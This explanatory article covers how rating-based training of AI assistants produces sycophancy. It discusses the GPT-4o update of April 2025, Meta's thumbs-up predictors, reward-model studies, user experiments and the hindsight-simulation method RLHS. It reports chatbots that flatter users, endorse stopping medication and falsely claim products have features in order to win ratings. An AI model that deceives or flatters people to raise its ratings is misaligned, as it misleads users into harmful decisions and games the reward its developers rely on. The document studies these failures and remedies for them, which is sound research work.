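# Training AI Assistants on Delayed Judgments and Outcomes Instead of Immediate User Approval

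## Why is a user's immediate approval a poor guide for training an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT get part of their manner and judgment from human ratings. People give an answer a thumbs-up or pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Most of these ratings are immediate approval, which people give at the end of an answer or conversation, before they know whether the advice worked. Several research groups have proposed supplementing or replacing these ratings with delayed judgments, in which people rate the same help after some or all of its consequences are known.

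### How ratings shape an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They then usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly.

Developers need a model of people's preferences because training calls for scores on far more answers than anyone could read. They first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. From these they train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number. In the usual formulation, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

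P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses, A and B, have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Then the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. Commercial developers combine several scores at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the company's criteria (whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them) and explains that the choice of signals and their weights shape the final behavior.

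A thumbs-up button records a user's verdict on a single answer, not a comparison between answers, so the reward model has to predict whether a user would click. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers from OpenAI's description that the company trained this type of reward model, and he suspects it was too easy to exploit. He writes that when reinforcement learning is given several rewards at once, it will optimize the simplest one.

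With either kind of data, the reward model captures what people approved of, but it has no access to their reasons or to what happened to them afterwards.

### A rating is a forecast

Immediate approval is a reasonable guide for some requests, such as a joke, because the user knows at once whether it was funny. But when a user asks which television to buy or whether to sign a lease, the value of the answer comes later, through what they do and how it turns out. Their rating at the end of the chat can only be a guess about that value.

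*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a user's utility as the sum of how good things are for that user, by the user's own preferences, over the period after the conversation, with later moments counting somewhat less. None of this has happened when the conversation ends, so a rating given then can express at most the utility the user expects, based on their current beliefs about the world. The paper calls this expected utility the foresight value, and feedback based on it foresight feedback.

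The problem is that those beliefs come from the assistant. The shopper believes that the television has a certain screen because the assistant said so. An assistant can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about its advice, and the reward model cannot distinguish between them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

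Liang and colleagues simulated a small market to test whether training on immediate ratings would teach a chatbot to mislead customers. The chatbot could see a table of three products and their features, but the customer had to ask about them. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three had. After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot claimed that two of them did. Satisfaction ratings rose steadily during training, while true utility, a score for how well the customer's choice met their needs, fell until it was negative. That can only happen when customers often buy products that fail their own requirement. Language models played the customers and raters, and the customers had no other way to check what the chatbot told them. The experiment therefore shows that training on immediate ratings can produce this kind of deception, but it doesn't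 estimate how often real users are misled.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or good judgment warrant, fits the same account. A user who arrives with a plan already expects it to go well. Endorsing the plan leaves that expectation unchanged, while pointing out a flaw lowers it just before the user rates the answer. If the flaw is real, pointing it out is the better answer, but that becomes clear only later.

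### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this failure in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to the longer of OpenAI's two published accounts, the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, a sensible addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

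OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests of ability and behavior looked good, but none of its pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model and their reactions are compared with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who try each model by hand, reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the test results and launched. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They add that users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the model's over-the-top validation.

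The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon began posting examples, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects several. ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user reported having quit medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

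OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," but did not define long-term satisfaction or say how it would measure it. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, testing for sycophancy and taking hand-testing more seriously, but did not repeat the pledge about long-term satisfaction.

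The thumbs signal's share of the blame is less certain than retellings suggest. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and that chief executive Sam Altman counted it among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. So the tendency existed before the April update, which made it worse.

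In this episode, thumbs-up rates were used twice, as a training signal and as one of the measures in the A/B test. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect that it was trained too heavily to be liked. The testers, whose judgment did not come from user ratings, were the ones who caught the problem.

### What Meta found in its own thumbs-up data

Engineers at Meta studied what leads users to click thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The engineers trained their main reward model on comparisons by paid annotators. They also trained smaller models to predict what users would do after a given reply, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up.

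Nie and colleagues found that the thumbs-up predictor's scores partly reflected things other than the quality of the reply, even though they correlated highly with the main reward model's scores and ranked successive versions similarly. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to score flattering pleasantries highly. Nie and colleagues connect this to the sycophancy that OpenAI had reported. Users also tended to skip the rating when the model asked a clarifying question and to react only to the concrete answer that followed. The predictor therefore favored long answers over good questions, even where the question made the answer possible. This is an early instance of the credit assignment problem, working out which earlier answer caused a later result. The predictor could also pick up on the type of conversation,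 since some types draw far more positive reactions than others, or on the user's mood a turn earlier, and neither has much to do with the quality of the reply.

Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on these predictors, because an assistant trained that way will find whatever raises the score, and they already knew several easy ways to raise it. They had also seen a version fail this way with their main reward model, which had learned from user traffic. That model scored version 12's answers above those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, yet in the live test the measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. They therefore used the predictors only to help rank several candidate answers that the assistant wrote to a prompt, and the best answers became training examples.

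The report gives no figures for how strongly thumbs-up clicks cluster at the end of conversations, and it describes the study behind these findings as small. Meta's aim was engagement, so its remedy protects that metric and leaves open whether the characters' answers helped users. Still, Meta's engineers had strong commercial reasons to use the signal, and they judged it too easy to game.

### Why a mild taste for agreement grows in training

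Neither company's account explains how a modest preference in the ratings becomes a marked habit in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) supplies a proof. It considers prompts in which the user has signaled a false belief, and compares replies that endorse the belief with replies that correct it. Ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training. Endorsement therefore becomes more common after training exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among endorsing replies than among correcting ones. When β is small, endorsing replies need only have the higher average reward. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences accurately, they have it exactly when the log-odds of a rater choosing the endorsing reply over the correcting one,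 averaged over all such pairs, are above zero. A majority for endorsement does not guarantee this, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly choose the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly favor endorsement.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong guess or objection to factual questions, then generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies per question. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, endorsement became more frequent on those questions and rarer on the others. Their theorems assume unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. They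 produced the test replies by instructing a model to agree or to correct, so the 30–40% figure describes the reward models and is weak evidence of how often deployed assistants flatter people.

They also conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person holds the mistaken belief. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman making much the same suggestion. Neither offers a test of it, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, since the person who clicks it is the one who wrote the prompt.

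### Four substitutes for immediate approval

Users' reactions can still be useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models resolved 9–32% more cases when they could draw on users' feedback. Yet when other language models compared the answers in pairs, they frequently favored the ones written without it. Counting resolved cases and asking a judge gave opposite results, so it matters how a developer measures whether help was good.

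Proposals for getting better feedback differ mainly in how they learn about the consequences of advice. The most direct is to ask the same person again once they have acted on it. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their first ratings after doing so, especially on accuracy and relevance. However, this delays the feedback, and some people will never reply.

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead of waiting for them. A language model generates a plausible decision and its result, and the evaluator sees both before giving a rating. Feedback arrives as fast as before, but its quality is limited by the quality of the simulation.

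A developer can also collect delayed judgments from some users and train a model to predict them from the conversation alone, so that every conversation gets a score on the day it takes place. That score is a surrogate, an early signal used in place of a later one. An assistant trained on it can learn to exploit its errors, just as it can with a thumbs-up predictor.

The remaining option is to measure the outcome itself instead of anyone's opinion of it, such as whether the software fault is gone or whether the television has the screen the customer asked for. Liang and colleagues could compute true utility because they had written the product table themselves. No such table exists for decisions like whether to leave a job or confront a parent.

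## Do people judge flattering or misleading advice more harshly later?

The case for delayed judgments assumes that people who liked a flattering or misleading answer at first will think less of it after seeing what followed. In the simulated shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings fell once the raters knew the outcome, but the products and purchases were invented. Studies of people with real problems only partly support the assumption. They clearly show that flattery earns higher ratings at first, but later ratings depend on whether the person finds out that the advice was bad, and on whom or what they blame for it.

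### How much flattery earns at first

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured immediate approval in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. Two of the experiments used four disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In each dispute, the readers had voted against the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. The 1,605 participants in these two experiments imagined being the poster and read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the voters.

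In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the others got one that did not.

Participants gave their ratings on seven-point scales as soon as they had finished. They rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

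The flattering replies also made participants 25–62% more convinced that they were in the right, depending on the experiment, and 10–28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Those who imagined a dispute then wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologized or admitted fault in that message, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

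Participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair," which suggests that they did not notice the flattery. In one experiment, participants who were told that a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who were told that the identical reply came from a person, but it shifted both groups' views of the dispute equally. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites older studies in which flattery from a computer made people feel better and give higher evaluations even when they recognized it as insincere or inaccurate. Users who notice flattery may therefore still rate it well, and their ratings probably will not fall until they learn that the advice was wrong.

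These experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Part of the gap in ratings could therefore reflect how much people dislike criticism.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having one model remove approving language from another's replies. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the neutral chatbot or a sycophantic one. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognizing their strengths (0.73) and for giving them certainty (0.39). Ratings of how much practical advice or new perspective the chatbots gave did not differ significantly.

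In another experiment, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and chose one to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. Their main reasons were that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

So flattery's advantage depends partly on the question people are asked. Developers might remove some of that advantage, without waiting for any consequences, by asking only about the information in an answer. But a longer experiment by the same team showed that using the word "helpful" in the question does not do this reliably.

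### How many people would have to change their minds

The size of flattery's initial advantage shows roughly how far later ratings must fall to cancel it. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Suppose that a share s of all users later discover that the advice was bad, hold the chatbot responsible and lower their rating by three points, while everyone else leaves theirs unchanged. The average rating then falls by 3s, so the advantage disappears only if s is more than 15%.

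That share is the product of two others:

s = (share who find out) × (share of those who blame the assistant)

If half of users find out and a third of those blame the assistant, s, the share who do both, is about 17%, which is just enough to erase flattery's lead in the ratings. If only a fifth find out, at the same rate of blame, s is about 7% and flattery still leads by 0.26 points. In that case, an assistant trained on these delayed ratings would still learn to flatter, though more slowly.

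The three-point drop is an assumption. The calculation also leaves out people who resented candid advice at first and later came to value it, and including them would help the candid answer. Still, the calculation shows that a delayed rating can fail even if everyone who knows they were misled is angry about it. Whether it does depends largely on how many people never find out, and how many find out but blame something other than the assistant.

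### Users who regret what they did

Some people turn against bad advice. The evidence comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs is high when, for example, Claude confirms a user's suspicion that the government is following them. Moral judgments are at risk when a user asks Claude to decide whether they are a good person. The typical case for actions is a user who has Claude write messages to a partner and sends them unchanged.

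The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the conversations from "none" to "severe" in each category. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common of the three severe ratings was for potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%).

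The team compared these grades with users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential to mislead received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at a much smaller group of conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was substantially below average when users appeared to have adopted someone else's moral judgment or taken an action that wasn't really theirs, but it was still above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief.

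The low ratings for regretted actions fit the case for delayed judgment, but they are partly a result of the method. The classifier recognized most of these cases by signs of regret, such as a user returning to the conversation to complain that the message "wasn't me." (The quote comes from a machine-written summary, which paraphrases users to protect their privacy.) Someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The finding shows that regret expressed to the assistant goes with a bad rating. We can't use it to estimate how many users who acted on bad advice came to regret it, because those who never returned to the conversation left no trace of their regret.

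The study also compares different conversations, usually with different people, so it doesn't track changes in any one person's rating. Users choose whether to click the buttons, and a click applies to the whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues had no way to know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply.

The result for false beliefs is harder to explain as a product of the method, and it is a bigger problem for delayed judgment. The researchers describe a cluster of about 50 conversations in which users came to believe in things like coordinated surveillance, a dead person who was secretly alive and stalking them, or the hidden feelings of a romantic interest. Many appeared to act on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation, yet most of these users kept their beliefs. A person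 who thinks that relatives are conspiring against them can read a family quarrel as further proof, so their later rating is no more reliable than their first, even after the consequences.

Training on immediate approval would pass this preference on, though perhaps in weakened form. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invite the assistant to validate a claim or make a personal decision for the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 32 replies to each and chose among them with a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of problematic ones. The reward model therefore did not show the users' apparent preference for these conversations, but it did not reliably counter it either. The model used to identify problematic replies was sometimes inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

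### Three weeks of flattery

People might also learn through repeated use that an assistant gives bad advice, even if they can't tell from one conversation. They could then start to distrust it and rate its later answers lower, without anyone asking them about the earlier ones.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed people for three weeks to see how repeated flattery affects them. They recruited 1,400 adults who matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and randomly assigned each to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot were asked to hold 12 conversations, four a week. Participants chose from 16 prompts about something possibly unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they responded to the user's views.

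After every conversation, participants rated how helpful it had been, how understood they felt and how likely they were to act on the advice. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral and challenging ones on all three throughout the study. Most ratings stayed flat or declined slightly over time, but the feeling of being understood rose, and it rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Participants also became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral version.

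Flattering advice kept its lead in the ratings for three weeks. That lead should have shrunk if bad results had taught these people to distrust flattery, so this is evidence against the idea that experience alone will correct the ratings. However, three weeks is short for some of the decisions involved, and the harm from a quarrel with a friend may take months to appear.

The study is weaker evidence about whether people judge the same advice differently later. Participants rated a new conversation each time, usually on a new topic, with a chatbot that kept no memory of the previous ones. They had time to see the consequences of the first week's advice before the third week, but the paper reports no second rating of advice from an earlier session.

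In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They did this by adding a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can turn up or down. They tracked participants' preferences over 20 daily sessions, with some participants talking about emotional subjects and others about politics. This design can show whether the appeal of a warm assistant grows or wears off with use, but it too is not designed to show what people think of a piece of advice after acting on it. Sharma and colleagues note that the trial found no discernible long-term benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

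In the three-week experiment, participants reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which could help delayed judgments. If they followed through, more of them would have experienced the consequences and had something to judge.

### People who never find out

In the cases so far, the user might at least have heard from an angry friend or noticed that a plan had failed. Other kinds of harm are very hard for the user to notice, because the user has nothing to compare the result with.

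*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 students new to machine learning, who had to repair two programs that trained prediction models badly. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as data in which one category vastly outnumbered the other. Every student worked with two chatbots. When a student voiced a mistaken theory about what was wrong, one chatbot endorsed it and the other corrected it. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when a message contained no mistake.

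Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the sycophantic chatbot, as measured by quizzes before and after the task. They also spent more time on unhelpful suggestions, and the models they repaired performed significantly worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews afterwards, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots.

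The program showed these students accuracy and several other scores for the model they were repairing, but a score of, say, 80% means little to a novice who doesn't know that 90% was possible. The two programs also had different errors, so the students could not directly compare their results with one chatbot against their results with the other. The gap between what happened to the students and what they noticed is striking, but with only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings, so "equally helpful" does not prove that they were indifferent.

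*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Students with a standard chat interface did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam where no one could use it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. Compared with students without AI, they did 127% better in practice and about as well on the exam.

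The students with the standard interface did not believe that they had learned less or done worse on the exam, even though they had already taken it and knew how it had gone. They could not know what they would have scored if they had practiced without the chatbot. A survey sent the day after the exam would presumably have collected favorable ratings from students whom the chatbot had harmed.

For a delayed judgment to work, the person needs to know how things turned out and have some idea of how they would have turned out with better advice. A shopper can easily get that idea by reading on the box that the television lacks the feature they asked for, but a student can't, and neither can someone whose career advice was mediocre rather than disastrous.

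### People who find out and blame something else

Even users who know that things went badly may not hold the assistant responsible. In the summaries by Sharma and colleagues, some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude told it that it had made them do stupid things, while others blamed themselves for not listening to their intuition. Conversations of this kind had a low overall rating, so self-blame evidently did not prevent bad ratings altogether. But these users all came back to say something, and users who conclude that the mistake was entirely their own have less reason to return and complain.

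A flattering chatbot's bad effects can also show up in how people judge someone else. In the three-week experiment, participants with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the gap between how well the chatbot and other people seemed to understand them had narrowed. The sycophantic chatbot still kept its higher ratings for helpfulness. If this interpretation is right, participants' friends and relatives suffered by comparison with the chatbot, while an end-of-study survey about the chatbot would have shown a success. The measure was exploratory and the difference is small, so the result suggests how misplaced blame could arise but doesn't show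 that it is common.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants became surer that they were right in a quarrel. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame toward the other person, compared with the neutral chatbot. The two findings are compatible, since a critical reply may lower people's confidence in their own side without a flattering reply making them more hostile to the other person. Neither team observed how people assign blame after acting on the advice, for example when the quarrel gets worse.

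### Asking the same person twice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK take part in a 20-minute conversation, then contacted them again a few weeks later. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the rate was 60% when the personal issue was severe and the recommendation was high-stakes.

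People do act on an assistant's advice, and after a few weeks many will have something to report. The trial found that the advice did not improve their well-being. According to Popular Science, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again at the follow-up. But well-being is a poor substitute for asking people to judge the advice again. A good suggestion about a job application may not improve someone's mood within two weeks, and their mood may improve for unrelated reasons. The follow-up also relied on people's own reports of what they had done.

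People often follow advice, but they can evidently reject a weak argument when they read it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice and found that few people adopted the badly justified advice. Users accept flattery and fluent misinformation because nothing in them looks weak at the time, so a later judgment would be most useful in those cases.

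*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* comes closest to the evidence this assumption requires, since its participants often revised their ratings after acting on the help. But the argument for delayed judgment holds only if ratings of flattering answers fall more than ratings of candid ones. People might instead lower their ratings of all advice by about the same amount once real life proves more complicated than the conversation. Flattering answers would then still be rated higher, and a reward model trained on the later ratings would still score them higher.

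A direct test would randomly give people flattering or candid answers to the same kinds of personal questions, then ask them to rate the advice immediately and again after they had acted. The flattery studies described here used random assignment but did not collect a second rating of the same advice. Luettgau and colleagues did follow up, but on what people did and how they felt. A good test would also record what happened between the two ratings and whether participants learned that the advice was wrong. Without that record, an unchanged rating could mean either that the advice was good or that the user never found out it was bad.

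## How does training on simulated hindsight work?

When developers survey users a few weeks after a conversation, some users who got bad advice will not have found out that it was bad. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) avoids this problem by showing every evaluator an outcome simulated by a language model before they give feedback. Liang and colleagues chose simulation because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would be expensive and ethically difficult. The final version of their paper appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* volume of that year's Association for Computational Linguistics meeting.

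### From a conversation to a training signal

RLHS begins with an ordinary conversation. In the shopping experiment, the language model Llama-3.1-70B plays a customer, and a smaller model plays the store's chatbot. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asks about three products. The chatbot's data list each product's eight features as present, absent or not specified, so the chatbot sometimes lacks the answer.

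The large model then makes the customer's decision. It reasons in writing about what it has heard, then buys product A, B or C, or nothing. At this point a lie can begin to harm the customer by changing what they buy.

Next, a world model predicts the outcome of the user's action. For a purchase, the outcome is mainly whether the product has the feature the customer needed. A purchase needs only one step, but the algorithm allows for a longer chain of actions and results, which a decision about a job or a course of study would need.

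The customer gives feedback only at this point. Liang and colleagues reasoned that people judge a service against others they have used, so their simulated customer visits two stores and says which one gave better service. They collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each chatbot they trained and set aside 1,000 to check the training.

The last step is standard preference training, using one of two methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a reward model, as is usual in RLHF, and adjusts the chatbot in small steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot without a reward model, making the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones.

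RLHS therefore differs from RLHF only in which replies the comparisons favor. The simulation runs only while the researchers collect comparisons, so customers who use the finished chatbot never encounter it. With PPO, the reward model learns from comparisons made in hindsight but scores new replies without information about their outcomes.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

To explain why the extra steps should help, Liang and colleagues start from the user's utility after the conversation, which they write as a discounted sum:

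U = γ^k · r(k) + γ^(k+1) · r(k+1) + … + γ^(k+N) · r(k+N)

Here k is the moment when the conversation ends, N is the number of later steps that count, and r(t) is how good step t is for the user. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9, a benefit ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same benefit now.

When the conversation ends, one can only estimate U by averaging over the possibilities, and the answer depends on whose probabilities one uses. The foresight value uses the user's:

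foresight value = sum over all states s of b(s) × EU(s)

A state s is one way the world might be, such as "television B has 8K resolution." EU(s) is the utility that the user can expect if s is true, given what they will go on to do. The term b(s) is the probability that the user assigns to s after talking to the assistant. The expected hindsight value has the same form, but it uses the world model's probabilities, P(s), in place of b(s):

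hindsight value = sum over all states s of P(s) × EU(s)

The assistant can change b(s) by saying something false, but it cannot change P(s) if the developers keep the world model separate from the conversation, for example by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

The conversation still affects EU(s) in both formulas because it influences what the user does next. Liang and colleagues want to keep that influence, but they think the conversation should affect the predicted future only through the user's actions. An assistant can then earn a better score by being persuasive only if it persuades people to do things that turn out well.

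They also claim that this works even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own world model. That model will make mistakes, but what the assistant tells the user does not affect them, so the assistant has no reason to try to influence those mistakes. Training can still reward the assistant for exploiting errors the world model already makes. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts that every television with an unlisted resolution will turn out to be 8K, training would favor a chatbot that steers customers toward those televisions.

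The separation is also incomplete on the evaluator's side, because the evaluator has been through the conversation and considers it along with the outcome. Liang and colleagues asked human participants doing the same task to think about "both your shopping experience and the item" they had bought. Hindsight removes the need to guess the result, but a customer who enjoyed being flattered can still rate the store higher for it.

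### Choosing between three televisions

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The store's data, which only the chatbot can see, show that television A has 8K and costs $1,860, and television C has 8K and costs $1,438. Television B costs $1,010, but the data do not specify its resolution.

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings correctly told the customer that A and C had 8K resolution, but then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K. It also said B could play 3D movies, which contradicts the data. The customer bought B and said it was for the 8K resolution. A chatbot trained with simulated hindsight said that A and C had 8K resolution and recommended C as the cheaper of the two, and the customer bought C.

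Liang and colleagues score such choices by their true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. When the customer cares about price, a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price the customer paid. If B lacks 8K, C is the cheapest suitable television and scores 1, while A scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. If B has 8K, it becomes the cheapest, and the scores for A and C fall.

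| Customer's choice | Price | 8K in the store's data | Utility if B lacks 8K | Utility if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television A | $1,860 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Television B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 | 1 |
| Television C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 | 0.70 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column also shows that the misled customer expected B to be worth 1, the highest possible score, because they believed it had 8K. To compare ratings with utility, Liang and colleagues rescale the five-point satisfaction ratings so that one point becomes −1 and five points becomes 1. They don't report a rating for this conversation, but a customer who rated the service purely by expected utility would give it five points when leaving the store and one point after finding that the television lacked 8K.

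The chatbot might have been lucky, since B's resolution was unlisted and could have been 8K. If the probability of that is q, buying B has an expected utility of 2q − 1 and buying C has an expected utility of about 1 − 0.3q, so B is the better choice only if q is above roughly 87%. A customer told that the store had no information about B's resolution would have little reason to be that confident and should buy C.

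In a similar example from the paper, a customer needed a television that could play 3D movies. The cheapest one, at $953, had no listing for that feature. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that this television could play 3D movies. The one trained with hindsight said that the feature was not specified and recommended a $1,475 television that had it. In both examples, the false claim was about information missing from the data.

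Training uses comparisons, so the effect of hindsight depends on which of two stores the customer prefers. Suppose customers compare stores only by utility and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. One store falsely sells B as an 8K television and the other honestly sells C. Before delivery, both purchases look like the cheapest 8K television available, so both seem to have a utility of 1 and customers prefer each store half the time. Once customers learn that B lacks 8K, the utilities are −1 and 1, and they prefer the honest store about 88% of the time.

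Under immediate feedback, lying scores higher than honesty when no product is suitable, as in the earlier example in which none of the three televisions had 8K. An honest chatbot sells nothing and scores 0, while a dishonest one sells a television that the customer expects to be worth 1, so the dishonest chatbot wins about 73% of the comparisons. With hindsight, its sale scores −1 and it wins about 27%.

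### How much of the outcome the evaluator sees

Liang and colleagues built two versions of hindsight. In partial hindsight, the evaluator receives limited information, such as whether the purchased product has the required feature, while in oracle hindsight the evaluator receives all the information about the outcome. Liang and colleagues consider partial hindsight more realistic because most shoppers learn about the product they bought but little about the ones they didn't buy.

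The difference between partial and full hindsight matters when a purchase is acceptable but not the best available. Under partial hindsight, a customer who buys A for $1,860 learns that it has 8K and is satisfied. With full information, the customer would also learn that C had 8K for $422 less, which is why A's true utility is 0.77. Partial hindsight therefore doesn't penalize the chatbot for hiding a better price, and the failure case Liang and colleagues show involves concealed price information.

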